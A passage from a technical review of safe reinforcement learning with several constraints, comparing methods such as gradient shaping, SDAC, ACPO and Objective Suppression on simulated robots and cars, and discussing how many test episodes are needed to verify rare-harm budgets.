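| Car-Circle, three constraints | 197; 0.72 | 22; 2.94 | 213; 1.44 | 5; 2.73 |
| Drone-Circle, two constraints | 367; 0.92 | 230; 0.84 | 425; 2.21 | 242; 0.84 |

The paper reports an average reward of 504 for random choice on Ball-Circle, but the four results used for that average have a mean of 696. With either figure, random choice earned the most reward on that task and exceeded the budgets by the widest margin.

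With three constraints, equal weighting and worst violation did badly on both reward and cost. On Car-Circle they earned almost no reward, and a cost still reached nearly three times its budget. Yao and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration. They say the conflicting penalties push the policy back whenever it moves away from its starting point.

Results vary widely between the algorithms behind these averages. On Ball-Circle with SAC, equal weighting earned a reward of 0.06 with a worst normalised cost of 3.57, while gradient shaping earned 253 with a worst cost of 0.14. With DDPG, the two methods were much closer: equal weighting earned 355 and gradient shaping 395, both with a worst cost of 1.04. The worst-violation method earned 363 with a worst cost of 0.93, so it met all three budgets, while gradient shaping narrowly exceeded one. Most of gradient shaping's lead in reward over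 equal weighting on this task comes from SAC and PPO.

Counting the combinations of robot and algorithm that met every budget in the Circle tasks shows where the method helps:

| Constraints | Gradient shaping | Equal weighting | Random choice | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Three | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

With two constraints, equal weighting met the budgets more often, but gradient shaping had a higher average reward on all three robots. Gradient shaping became the safer method only after the minimum speed was added. Many of the failures in both rows were small, with worst normalised costs between 1.01 and 1.10.

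The Goal tasks, which used only PPO, give weaker support. On Point-Goal with two constraints, gradient shaping earned 16.7 at 0.84, against 1.5 at 1.03 for equal weighting. But on Car-Goal with two constraints, random choice was slightly better than gradient shaping on both measures, with 31.4 at 1.03 against 30.6 at 1.11. On Car-Goal with three constraints, gradient shaping met the budgets but earned only 2.2, with a standard deviation of 5.2.

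Yao and colleagues also increased the number of constraints on Ball-Circle and found that gradient shaping kept its performance while equal weighting and worst violation struggled. The new constraints had speed limits and boundary positions similar to the existing ones. This similarity favours a method designed to drop near-duplicates, so the result is weaker evidence about a robot with ten different harms.

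It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from dropping constraints, because gradient shaping also weakens the penalties. With three constraints, it reduces the average factor on each penalty from 1 to at most 1/3, which by itself could help a robot explore early in training, before the multipliers have adjusted. The comparison has no baseline with equal factors of 1/N, which would separate the two effects. The weaker penalties don't explain why gradient shaping was so much safer than random choice, which penalises each harm at least as much on average for the same multipliers. One possible reason is that gradient shaping scales down the gradient it picks, so it makes smaller changes from one update to the next.

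### What happens to a dropped constraint

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the squared length of the cost gradient, averaged over T updates:

C_0/(αT) + G²(n_R + n_C) + αG²L/2.

Here C_0 is the gap between the starting cost and the lowest possible cost, α is the step size, and G and L bound the gradient length and curvature of each cost. On average, each update drops n_R redundant constraints and n_C conflicting ones. Longer training shrinks the term with C_0, and smaller steps shrink the term with L, but neither affects the middle term.

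If the rule drops one constraint per update on average, the middle term is already G². Leaving the multipliers aside, the method uses a single cost gradient times a factor of at most 1, so its squared length can never exceed G² anyway. The bound therefore adds no information in the example with three constraints, where the rule drops an average of 4/3 per update. Even a small cost gradient would not show that the robot is within its budgets, only that small changes to the policy no longer reduce the cost much. Yao and colleagues see some benefit in the leftover error because it can help training escape a poor local optimum.

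For a designer who wants to keep catastrophes separate from minor harms, the more serious problem is that the rule doesn't account for severity. Suppose a car has budgets for collisions, lane departures and driving too slowly. If avoiding collisions overlaps with staying in lane and conflicts with keeping up speed, the collision constraint is in the same position as top speed in the example above. The rule drops it in two-thirds of updates, and its average factor is half that of the other two constraints. A high multiplier doesn't prevent this, because the cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients.

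This is an inference from the algorithm, and Yao and colleagues didn't test it. All their costs are 1 per offending step, and the worst normalised cost doesn't show which budget a robot broke. The collision multiplier would keep rising while the car was over its collision budget, so updates that picked the collision constraint would become stronger, but only after more collisions. A designer could instead apply the collision gradient at every update and use gradient shaping only for the minor harms.

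### Keeping every constraint in the update

Training can also deal with opposed gradients without dropping a constraint. For the robot with m = 1.5 and s = 1, an update of length 0.1 in the direction that reduces slow steps fastest lowers them from 31% to 27%, but raises fast steps from 31% to 33%. An update of the same length that only reduces s lowers both to 29%. Equal weighting with equal multipliers produces this second update because the opposed parts of the two gradients cancel. Yao and colleagues accept that averaging the gradients should in principle lead to the best policy, but see conflicting gradients as a practical problem for robots that learn by exploring.

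Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the constraints and solve for a step that satisfies them together. Their method, CoMOGA, is for robots with several rewards as well as several costs. The conflicts it is designed to prevent are between rewards: an update that raises one reward must not lower another. It finds the smallest change of parameters Δ that meets a list of requirements,

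minimise ΔᵀHΔ subject to g_k·Δ ≥ ω_k e_k for every reward k, and J_i + b_i·Δ ≤ d_i for every harm i,

where g_k is the gradient of reward k, e_k is the most that reward could rise within the trust region, and ω_k is the user's preference for it. If the solution is too long for the trust region, the method shortens it. When the robot is over any budget, the update leaves out the rewards and considers only the safety constraints. If no step satisfies all the rows, the policy stays as it is.

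In one set of tests, simulated two-legged and four-legged robots had to follow speed commands and save energy under separate constraints on balance, body height and foot-contact timing. Across five random seeds, CoMOGA met all three constraints on both robots and offered the best range of trade-offs between speed tracking and energy use. In another set, two robots shared an arena, each with its own collision budget. CoMOGA met those budgets too, while two of the four competing methods broke a constraint in at least one task.

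Kim and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time on the legged robots. When they replaced the joint solution for the safety constraints with Lagrange multipliers, the costs became unstable. When they kept the joint solution but added the rewards together, the robots still met their constraints but performed less well. Solving for the constraints together therefore seems to keep the costs stable. The tests weren't designed to make the safety constraints conflict, so they provide only limited evidence about conflicting harms.

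Kim and colleagues acknowledge that never lowering any reward may limit the policies the robot can learn. The method doesn't rank harms by severity in its safety rows either, but it never drops one row to make room for another while a joint solution exists.

### One expert per constraint

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, separates the constraints inside the network. It trains robots from recorded data, without letting them explore, and uses the same kinds of boundary, top-speed and minimum-speed costs. Its action model, a sequence model, chooses each action based on the recent history, the remaining budget for each harm, and a target for the reward still to be earned. If that target is too high, the robot may exceed its budgets to reach it.

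CORMA sets the target with one expert network per constraint. For each harm, Ni and colleagues select the recorded runs whose cost is in the lower half, then keep the fifth of those with the highest reward. The expert learns to predict the remaining reward in these runs, as a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i (unrelated to the conflict threshold σ). A further network, the router, looks at the robot's state and the share of each budget left, and gives the experts weights α_i that add up to 1. The combined target has mean

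μ = Σ (α_i μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ (α_i / σ_i²),

so experts with more confident predictions count for more.

Suppose the top-speed expert predicts a reward of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the boundary expert predicts 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the router weights them equally. The combined mean is 68, which is close to the more confident prediction but still above it, so the robot aims for more reward than the boundary expert predicts for a run with few crossings. The router learns its weights by predicting rewards in the recorded data, so the weights don't measure how serious each harm is. The action model still receives every remaining budget separately, which may correct a target that is too high.

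On ten tasks, eight of them with three constraints, CORMA met every budget, with worst normalised costs from 0.89 to 0.98. A version with a single expert for all the constraints broke at least one budget on every task. On Ball-Circle with three constraints, the single expert reached a normalised cost of 1.87 and also earned less reward, 73.8 against CORMA's 80.9, on a scale where 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest rewards in the data.

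Separate experts alone weren't sufficient. Ni and colleagues also tested a version that kept the experts and the router but chose actions with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. CORMA uses Mamba, a different type of sequence model. Across 30 combinations of task and budgets that appeared in the training data, CORMA met all the budgets in 26 and the Transformer version in 14. CORMA's four failures were all among the 15 combinations with three constraints, and the largest was 9% over budget.

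In another test, Ni and colleagues removed every recorded run that met all the budgets, so the robot had to combine behaviour from runs that each met only some of them. CORMA met the budgets on all 12 tasks. A Transformer that received all the remaining budgets but had no experts met them on one.

The last test used nine tasks with three constraints each and combinations of budgets that weren't in the training data. CORMA met every budget, with an average reward of 82.4 and an average worst normalised cost of 0.97. The Transformer without experts had a slightly higher average reward, 85.2, but it exceeded at least one budget on every task, and its average worst normalised cost was 1.85. CORMA's worst costs were only 1% to 6% below budget, and the table doesn't show how much the results varied between training runs.

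The new budgets were also close to the old ones. Ni and colleagues measured the distance between them as the root mean square of the relative changes and kept it to 5% for these nine tasks. They went up to 15% on Drone-Circle, where CORMA again stayed within its budgets. Cutting the collision budget to a tenth would be far outside the tested range.

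## Walking robots that begin by breaking their limits

CORMA learned from recorded runs, some of which already met every budget. A robot that learns by trial and error has no such examples, and its first policy often breaks several budgets at once. Training has an infeasible start if no policy reachable in one update meets them all. The recovery step in CPO repairs a single broken budget. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) introduces a repair step for any number of budgets and tests it on simulated walking robots.

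### Three robots and three limits

Two of the robots, MIT's Mini-Cheetah and Unitree's Laikago, have four legs. The third, Agility Robotics' Cassie, has two. Each has to follow commands for forward speed and turning rate over an episode of 500 steps. The reward falls with the squared difference between the commanded and actual motion, and slightly with power use. Three costs have separate limits:

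| Cost | Cost per step | Limit on the average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Body angle | 1 if the body tilts by 15 degrees or more | 0.025 |
| Height | 1 if the centre of mass drops to 0.3 m (Mini-Cheetah), 0.35 m (Laikago) or 0.7 m (Cassie) | 0.025 |
| Foot timing | The share of feet on the ground when they should be in the air, or the reverse | 0.4 |

The timing schedule makes the four-legged robots trot and Cassie walk. A robot that doesn't lift its feet scores 0.5 on foot timing, so it needs to step only a little to meet the limit of 0.4. Kim and colleagues chose a loose limit because they don't consider stepping essential to safety. Training discounts the costs with γ = 0.99, which turns the limits into budgets of 2.5, 2.5 and 40 out of a possible 100.

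When a robot falls, the simulator freezes it until the episode ends. If it lies tilted and low, it incurs the angle and height costs on every remaining step. Without discounting, a robot that falls halfway through one episode in twenty averages 12.5 such steps per 500-step episode, or 0.025 per step, which is exactly the limit. An untrained network sends the joints more or less random commands, and if these make the robot fall at step 100 of every episode, its angle cost averages 0.8 per step, 32 times the limit.

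A trained robot can stay within these limits, but a single update can't teach a falling robot to walk. The trust region in these experiments has size δ = 0.001. For a single joint command with normally distributed noise, this lets the average command shift by about 4.5% of a standard deviation. Training therefore takes many updates to reach any policy within the budgets, and the algorithm has to select which costs to lower in the meantime.

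### Repairing all the budgets in one step

The algorithm is called SDAC, for safe distributional actor-critic. It is "distributional" because its networks predict the spread of future costs as well as their average. This lets a designer limit a measure of risk, though the walking experiments limited only the average. When any steps inside the trust region meet every budget, SDAC takes the one that raises the reward most, as CPO does. Otherwise it uses a repair step called gradient integration, which ignores the reward.

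In the notation used for CPO, with b_i for the gradient of J_i and Δ for the step, gradient integration solves the quadratic programme

minimise ½ΔᵀHΔ subject to b_i·Δ ≤ −c_i for every i,

where

c_i = min(√(2δ b_iᵀH⁻¹b_i), J_i − d_i + ζ).

It therefore looks for the smallest step that lowers each cost i by at least c_i. The square root is the largest reduction in J_i that any step inside the trust region could achieve, according to the linear approximation. The other term is the reduction needed to bring the cost below its budget by a margin ζ. If the cost is already further below its budget than that, c_i is negative and the cost may rise, but only until it is ζ below the budget. If the step is too long for the trust region, it is shortened without changing direction.

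Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy problem that has two parameters, x_1 and x_2, and two constraints, x_1 ≥ 0 and x_1 ≤ 2x_2. The excesses over the limits are e_1 = −x_1 and e_2 = x_1 − 2x_2. Training starts at (−2.5, −3), which violates both constraints, and each update can move the parameters a distance of at most 1.

With no margin, the first repair step has to satisfy Δ_1 ≥ 1 and 2Δ_2 − Δ_1 ≥ √5. The smallest step that does so is (1, 1.62), which shrinks to (0.53, 0.85) to fit the trust region. The alternative is to repair one constraint at a time, always taking x_1 ≥ 0 first if it fails and always using a full-length step. The table follows both rules until they meet both constraints, with zero for any constraint that holds:

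| Update | Joint repair: e_1 | Joint repair: e_2 | One at a time: e_1 | One at a time: e_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 2.32 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.26 |
| 5 | | | 0.39 | 2.03 |
| 6 | | | 0 | 3.03 |
| 7 | | | 0 | 0.79 |
| 8 | | | 0.29 | 0 |
| 9 | | | 0 | 0 |

Joint repair takes four updates, while single repair takes nine. The first three single repairs almost double e_2, and later repairs of e_2 violate x_1 ≥ 0 two more times. A walking robot could have the same problem if learning to lift its feet on time made it fall more often.

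Joint repair reduces each cost less when the gradients conflict. If two costs are both far over budget and the angle between their gradients is θ (measured with H), each falls by cos(θ/2) times the most it could fall in one update that targeted it alone. This fraction is 71% for gradients at right angles and 53% in the toy problem, and it approaches zero as the gradients become opposed.

The cap on c_i makes each far-off constraint touch the edge of the trust region. Kim and colleagues introduced it to keep costs with large gradients from dominating the step. Changing a cost's units would do no harm even without the cap, because it multiplies the gradient and the excess by the same number. The cap matters when one cost is much further from its budget than another. If e_1 were 100 in the toy problem and e_2 still 3.5, the first update would lower e_2 by only 0.03 without the cap and by 1.18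 with it, as before.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Kim and colleagues prove that gradient integration meets every budget after a finite number of updates if four conditions hold:

1. Each cost is a differentiable, convex function of the policy's parameters.
2. The gradients are Lipschitz continuous, which means that they change at a limited rate as the parameters change.
3. The eigenvalues of H stay above some positive number, so that every change of parameters has a noticeable effect on the policy.
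4. Some policy meets every budget with more than ζ to spare.

The trust region must also be small enough, and a smaller margin requires a smaller trust region. In outline, any cost too far over budget to repair in one update falls by at least a fixed amount at each update. Once the excess is small enough to repair in one update, the next update brings the cost within budget, and the margin covers the error of the linear approximation.

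The fourth condition also guarantees that the quadratic programme has a solution. Because the costs are convex, the straight step from the current policy to the strictly feasible one satisfies every row. If no feasible policy exists, the rows may contradict one another. A designer might, for example, require Cassie's centre of mass to stay above 0.7 m and below 0.6 m on almost every step. Raising the body can then lower one cost and increase the other. If the gradients are exactly opposed, no step lowers both. The programme may also keep finding steps that never lead to a feasible policy. The theorem gives no limit on the number of updates, so an operator whose robot is still over budget can't use it to tell whether the repair is slow or impossible.

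The theorem does not cover the walking experiments, because costs are not convex in a neural network's parameters and the margin ζ is too large. Kim and colleagues set ζ to the smallest budget, 2.5. For body angle and height, whose budgets are also 2.5, the fourth condition then requires an expected cost below zero, which is impossible because the costs are never negative. With this setting, the repair step targets no tilting, no crouching, and a foot-timing cost of 37.5. Training returns to maximizing the reward as soon as it can meet the actual budgets.

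The theory also does not prove that joint repair is faster. Kim and colleagues derive a worst-case number of updates for small problems, using a simplified version of the update, and this number grows with the numbers of states and actions. The bound for single repairs differs only in a term that depends on how the gradients combine. They argue that this term favours joint repair if the estimated effects of actions on costs are normally distributed, but acknowledge that those effects are not normally distributed.

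### Results on the walking robots

Kim and colleagues compared SDAC with CPO, WCSAC (a Lagrangian method) and OffTRC, an earlier trust-region algorithm that reuses old experience. They trained each method with five random seeds. SDAC had the highest reward on all three robots and the fewest violations, where a violation means that at least one cost exceeded its limit. On average, it needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the next best method to satisfy all three constraints. CPO and OffTRC reliably stayed within the limits but took longer to reach them, while WCSAC did not stay within them and had the lowest reward.

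SDAC also estimates costs differently from the other methods, so the factor of 1.93 reflects more than the repair step. A separate test changed only the repair rule, replacing gradient integration with a fixed order: body angle first, then height, then foot timing. With this rule, SDAC took longer to satisfy the constraints, and its training curves were less stable. A designer who cared most about falls would choose roughly this order, because it puts the two safety limits before the stepping requirement. Kim and colleagues didn't test other orders.

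These tests come closer than the bombs and mines to a case where some harms matter more than others, but they still don't cover a rare catastrophe. An untrained robot falls often, and each fall adds a cost on hundreds of steps, so the algorithm gets a strong signal about how to adjust the policy.

Computation grows with the square of the number of constraints, K. The algorithm needs K gradients, each with one entry per network parameter, and about K² inner products between them. Going from three constraints to thirty would require a hundred times as many inner products. With three, the burden was modest. Training Mini-Cheetah for 3 million steps took 8.4 hours with SDAC, compared with 6.5 with OffTRC, 16.4 with WCSAC and 2.0 with CPO. If there are many constraints, Kim and colleagues suggest using a random subset at each update. A designer could still include the constraint on the most serious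 harm every time.

### Fixed penalties for the same three costs

Kim and colleagues also trained Mini-Cheetah with no budgets. They subtracted a weighted sum of the three costs from the reward and used TQC, a strong algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning. They tried 63 sets of weights in an automated search, then trained with each of the five best sets using five seeds. Across those five sets, the weight on body angle ranged from 1.3 to 6.6, and the weight on height from 0.19 to 0.55.

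TQC had difficulty bringing the height cost below its limit with any of the five sets of weights. The set with the lowest height cost also had the lowest reward. SDAC kept all three costs within their limits without any search for weights. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed penalties, because the search optimized for reward rather than for meeting the limits. A search for weights that met the limits might have found better ones, but it would have needed those limits as targets, so the designer would already have had to specify separate budgets.

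### Repair by adding up the broken costs

*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) describes ACPO, which starts training with a loose budget and alternates between two stages. The first maximises the reward within the current budget. The second minimises the cost while holding the reward at the level just reached, and the lower cost becomes the new budget. If training settles on a policy that is still over the desired budget, a projection stage moves to the nearest policy within a tighter budget. Ma and colleagues chose the loose initial budget to encourage exploration, but it also avoids an infeasible start if it is above the untrained robot's cost.

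With several harms, the cost-minimising stage minimises the plain sum of the costs that exceed their budgets, which brings back the problem of the aggregated cost. In the example used for the worst-violation rule, the delivery robot took route B on 52% of its trips and route C on 40%, and broke both budgets with about 110 scuffs and 0.8 collisions. A step of length 0.1 that minimises the sum, with the reward held constant, moves trips from B to C, so scuffs fall to 94 but collisions rise to 0.90. Gradient integration, with the same step length and no margin, lowers scuffs to 101 and collisions to 0.63, but also lowers the reward from 8.56 to 7.98 per trip.

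Dividing each cost by its budget before adding would only reverse the exchange, giving about 126 scuffs and 0.70 collisions. No step from this starting point can lower both harms while keeping the reward. In the next round of ACPO, scuffs would be within budget, so the sum would include only collisions. Minimising it would move trips back to route B.

Ma and colleagues tested a set of eight costs on a simulated Go1, another four-legged robot from Unitree. Each cost had a budget of 2 per episode, but five stayed near zero throughout. The other three measured vertical movement, rolling and pitching, and abrupt changes in joint commands. The table gives averages over five seeds, and "IPO, tightening" is IPO with budgets that shrink on a fixed schedule.

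| Method | Reward | Abrupt commands | Rolling and pitching | Vertical movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 0.93 | 1.44 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| IPO, tightening | 0.86 | 1.52 | 1.63 | 0.60 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0.64 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 | 0.29 | 1.54 | 1.04 |

ACPO earned 9% more reward than plain IPO and 15% more than PPO-Lagrangian. Every method met every budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding up the costs that exceed their budgets is a good way to bring them back within budget. The costs were also easy to add, because Ma and colleagues used a smooth function to limit each one to between 0 and 1 per step and gave them all the same budget. If scuffs and collisions went through the same function, a scuff would still count about as much as a collision. Ma and colleagues leave a guarantee for the projection stage to future work.

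### Newer repair methods

A more recent method, from Hao, Liu and Xu's *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), merges the harms completely. It combines all violations at a given moment into one number and trains a network to predict the resulting long-term risk. If the direction that raises the reward conflicts with the one that lowers the risk, the update removes the conflicting part of each. Hao and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include exact gradients, training comes close to the lowest achievable risk in a finite number of updates. Unlike the theorem for gradient integration, this result doesn't require a feasible policy. But the policy with the lowest merged risk may still cause too many collisions, and the method has no separate collision budget to check this against. Hao and colleagues also note that their risk signal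 weakens as violations become more severe, so it is better at preventing violations than at recovering from them.

*LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) keeps the budgets separate. Lim and Yoo object that gradient integration relies on general-purpose solvers, which can fail or return erratic steps when constraint gradients are nearly parallel. Their method first replaces the gradients of the reward and costs with an equal number of perpendicular directions, in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the constraints. The trust region becomes a ball in these coordinates. With three constraints, the method searches over at most four numbers to find a step, however large the network is.

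LOCU also leaves out any constraint that no step inside the trust region could break, which doesn't affect the solution. When several gradients are nearly parallel, it uses one of them to build the coordinates but still enforces all the constraints, whereas gradient shaping drops near-duplicates from the update. LOCU measures the angles between gradients with H, so they don't depend on how the network stores its parameters. From an infeasible start, its repair step lowers the costs that are over budget while keeping the others within budget, as far as the linear approximation is accurate.

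Lim and Yoo report that LOCU met every budget in tests with narrow feasible regions and in tests with strongly linked constraints, losing around 21% of its return in both settings. Competing methods frequently exceeded their budgets and lost 26–49% of their return in one setting and 13–32% in the other, where some lost less than LOCU. LOCU also performed consistently from infeasible starts, but its theory, like that of Kim and colleagues, assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists.

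## Collisions and lane departures in simulated driving

Drifting over a lane marking usually does no damage, but hitting a pedestrian may kill someone. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) trained simulated cars with a separate cost for each kind of harm. Several of them work at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles.

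The task comes from Safe Bench, a set of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The car receives an overhead view of the scene, along with its speed, lane position and distances to nearby objects. It controls its acceleration and steering and earns reward for progress along a set route.

A collision adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so an episode has at most one. Each step outside the lane also adds a cost of 1, but the episode continues and these costs accumulate. A car trained with fixed penalties averaged 0.55 collisions and 63 lane departures per episode. Collisions would therefore make up less than 1% of a plain sum of the two costs. A crash could lower that sum, because it adds only 1 and prevents any lane departures on the rest of the route.

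The collision cost is itself an aggregate that covers hitting both pedestrians and kerbs. Even a separate collision budget would therefore let the car hit more pedestrians if it hit fewer kerbs.

### How Objective Suppression combines the harms

Zhou and colleagues argue that when training combines the reward and the harms in one weighted sum, it is hard to choose weights that keep one harm from overshadowing another. Their example is Recovery RL, an earlier method with two policies. One policy is trained to maximise the reward. A safety critic, a network that predicts future harm, checks each action this policy proposes, and a recovery policy takes over if the action looks too risky. The recovery policy minimises a weighted sum of the harms.

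Recovery RL was tested on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. When the cost of collapsing had a high weight, the recovery policy ignored the obstacles and collisions rose sharply. When it had a low weight, the robot tended to collapse in front of the obstacles.

Objective Suppression, the new method, changes the balance from state to state. It trains one critic per harm. Write Q_i for the predicted discounted total of harm i after a given action in a given state, and Q_R for the same prediction of reward. Each update makes actions with a high score more likely, where the score is

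exp(−κ Σ Q_i) Q_R − Σ w_i Q_i².

The exponential factor shrinks the reward term as predicted harm rises, and κ sets how fast. Each harm's term grows with the square of its prediction, because the method multiplies the predicted harm by its estimated probability and uses Q_i for both.

Suppose κ = 1. If the critics predict 0.1 collisions and no lane departures, the exponential factor is 0.90. If they predict two steps outside the lane and no collisions, it is 0.14. The exponent adds the predictions without weights, so two steps outside the lane reduce the reward far more than a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The squared terms are 0.01 and 4, so the collision weight would have to be 400 times the lane weight for the weighted terms to be equal.

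The method thus has separate signals but no separate budgets. Its formulation gives every harm the same limit, ε, although a sensible limit for collisions would be far lower than one for lane departures. Zhou and colleagues assume that ε is small and leave it out of the score. They combine the method with Recovery RL, which switches to the recovery policy at a single threshold for all harms. The designer still sets every w_i by hand, and no multiplier rises if the car collides too often.

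### Fewer violations and less progress

Each method trained for 200,000 steps with three random seeds, followed by 50 test drives. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the seeds:

| Method | Reward | Collisions | Lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 159 ± 16 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 63 ± 4 |
| Recovery RL | 125 ± 50 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 33 ± 20 |
| Objective Suppression | 83 ± 23 | 0.078 ± 0.008 | 13 ± 9 |

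Compared with Recovery RL, the new method cut collisions by two-thirds and lane departures by 61%. Its reward was also a third lower, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as "a small decrease in task reward". The reward was almost 50% lower than with fixed penalties.

A car can also cause fewer violations by driving less far. The reward measures progress, so dividing by it gives a rough correction. Per 100 units of reward, Recovery RL had 0.19 collisions and 27 lane departures, while Objective Suppression had 0.09 and 16. These rates are about half as high for collisions and 40% lower for lane departures, so less driving doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, Recovery RL varied so much between seeds that its difference from Objective Suppression is less than two standard errors on all three measures. Objective Suppression's improvement in safety over fixed penalties is much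 clearer.

The Ant results, averaged over five seeds, are less one-sided. Recovery RL had 6.5 collisions and 0.42 collapses. With κ = 3, Objective Suppression had 4.4 collisions, 0.43 collapses and 5% less reward. With κ = 1, collisions fell to 2.9 but collapses rose to 0.54. That rise is within the variation between seeds, but a budget for collapses would have pushed training to reverse it. Oddly, the lower κ, which suppresses the reward less, led to fewer collisions and less reward. Zhou and colleagues say the effect of κ needs more thorough study.

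They also tried a variant on proprietary data from thousands of miles of real driving. The variant improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% relative to Recovery RL. A single score combining the two could have shown a large safety gain that came almost entirely from smoother braking. They also deployed the method on real vehicles and report that its performance matched the simulation, but give no figures.

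### Cars with a budget for each harm

Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, did give each harm its own budget. They trained a car in Duckietown, a platform for small robot vehicles, to travel as far as possible while staying near the centre of its lane. The average deviation could be at most 0.5 decimetres, and the car could have at most 0.02 collisions per episode. They used Lagrangian training with one multiplier per cost. (The paper prints the multiplier update with its sign reversed, which is probably a misprint.)

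| Method | Lane deviation (budget 0.5) | Collisions (budget 0.02) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, continuous actions | 0.31 | 0.05 | 62.4 |
| Separate budgets, discrete actions | 0.66 | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| Fixed weights, continuous actions | 1.04 | 0.34 | 51.3 |
| Fixed weights, discrete actions | 0.99 | 0.38 | 46.6 |

The cars with separate budgets did better on all three measures, although the differences in reward for continuous actions are uncertain with only two seeds. Neither car met its collision budget. The continuous version stayed well within its lane budget but had 2.5 times the permitted collisions. It would have passed on an equal-weight sum of the two costs, with a score of 0.36 against a limit of 0.52.

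In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use a separate threshold and critic for each harm, for cars at simulated intersections. If a cyclist cuts in ahead while another vehicle follows too closely, braking lowers the risk of hitting the cyclist but raises the risk of being hit from behind. They found that the gradients of some pairs of constraints often opposed each other during ordinary Lagrangian training. They also argue that the multipliers, which change only between episodes, adapt too slowly for a danger that develops in less than a second.

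Lian and colleagues' method gives each constraint's gradient an additional weight, based on how hard the constraint has been to meet and how great the risk is at that moment. The weight increases as the risk rises, whereas gradient shaping may drop the collision constraint even when a crash is close. They report fewer collisions than with competing methods. The car doesn't need the weights after training, so they add no delay on the road.

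### Dangers that the car rarely meets

An expected cost counts each situation in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose that on one drive in 10,000 a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the car hits the pedestrian half the time. This adds 0.00005 to the expected number of collisions per drive, a twentieth of a budget of one per 1,000 drives. Improving the car's response therefore does little to help training meet the budget. Zhou and colleagues object to expected-cost budgets for this reason.

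If collisions have a separate budget, the car can't use good lane-keeping to offset collisions with pedestrians who appear suddenly, but it can still offset them by avoiding other collisions. A designer could add a budget for these pedestrian collisions, but would have to anticipate the situation and find enough examples of it.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger model, the uniformly constrained MDP. It requires

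Q_i(s, a) ≤ ε

for every harm i and every state-action pair that the policy can reach. The pairs at the start of an episode are among them, so the average harm over whole episodes is also at most ε. The model is meant to be less strict than a ban on dangerous states. For example, a car that meets another in a narrow corridor takes a risk by entering, and a ban would keep it out. A limit on expected harm is supposed to let it enter and learn to negotiate.

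As defined, however, the model doesn't allow even that risk. Q_i includes the harm in the current state, so it is at least 1 at the moment of a collision. If ε is below 1, any policy that can ever reach a collision breaks the limit there, which makes the model as strict as a collision budget of zero. Exempting the collision itself would help little, because one step earlier, when the car can no longer stop, the expected number of collisions is already close to 1.

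The training method enforces the constraint much more loosely. Exact enforcement would take a separate multiplier for each harm in every state-action pair. Augmented Lagrangian methods have the same problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a continuous state space would in theory need infinitely many multipliers. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by calculating the multipliers from the critics' predictions, and they weight each state-action pair by how often the policy visits it. When the critic predicts the danger behind the van, the suppressed reward makes it easier for the car to learn to brake, but the situation still occurs in only one drive in 10,000, so it gets little weight in training.

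### Checking a budget of one in a thousand

If a harm occurs with probability p per episode, the probability of n episodes without it is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001, a tester needs enough episodes that a policy exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.

Showing with 95% confidence that an event's rate is below p takes about 3/p episodes without the event, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The delivery robot's budget of 0.1 collisions per 1,000 trips would therefore take about 30,000 trips without a collision to verify. Fifty test drives without a collision would show only that the rate is below about 6%.

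If one collision occurs, the tester needs about 4,740 episodes in total to reach the same conclusion. A good policy can easily fail the shorter test, which requires 3,000 episodes without a collision. Its chance of passing is only 22% if it collides at half the permitted rate, and 74% if it collides at a tenth of the permitted rate.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how many random test episodes it takes to estimate how often an agent fails. In a racing simulator, estimating a car's crash probability to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 11,000 episodes. For a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes, it took 510,000, more than were used to train it. Of 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training, 36 never fell during the random tests, so the tests couldn't rank those 36.

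The remedy is to train a network on earlier, less reliable versions of the agent to predict which starting conditions tend to lead to failure. The tester then samples those conditions more often and gives each resulting failure proportionally less weight, which keeps the estimate correct on average. This reduced the number of episodes from 11,000 to 750 for the car and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. The savings depend on the final agent failing in ways similar to the earlier versions.

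Measures of severe outcomes need large samples too. *BCPPO* (2026) adds occasional cost spikes to robot tasks and reports the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. But it tests each trained policy on only 20 episodes, so that figure is the cost of a single episode.

### What a critic learns from a rare harm

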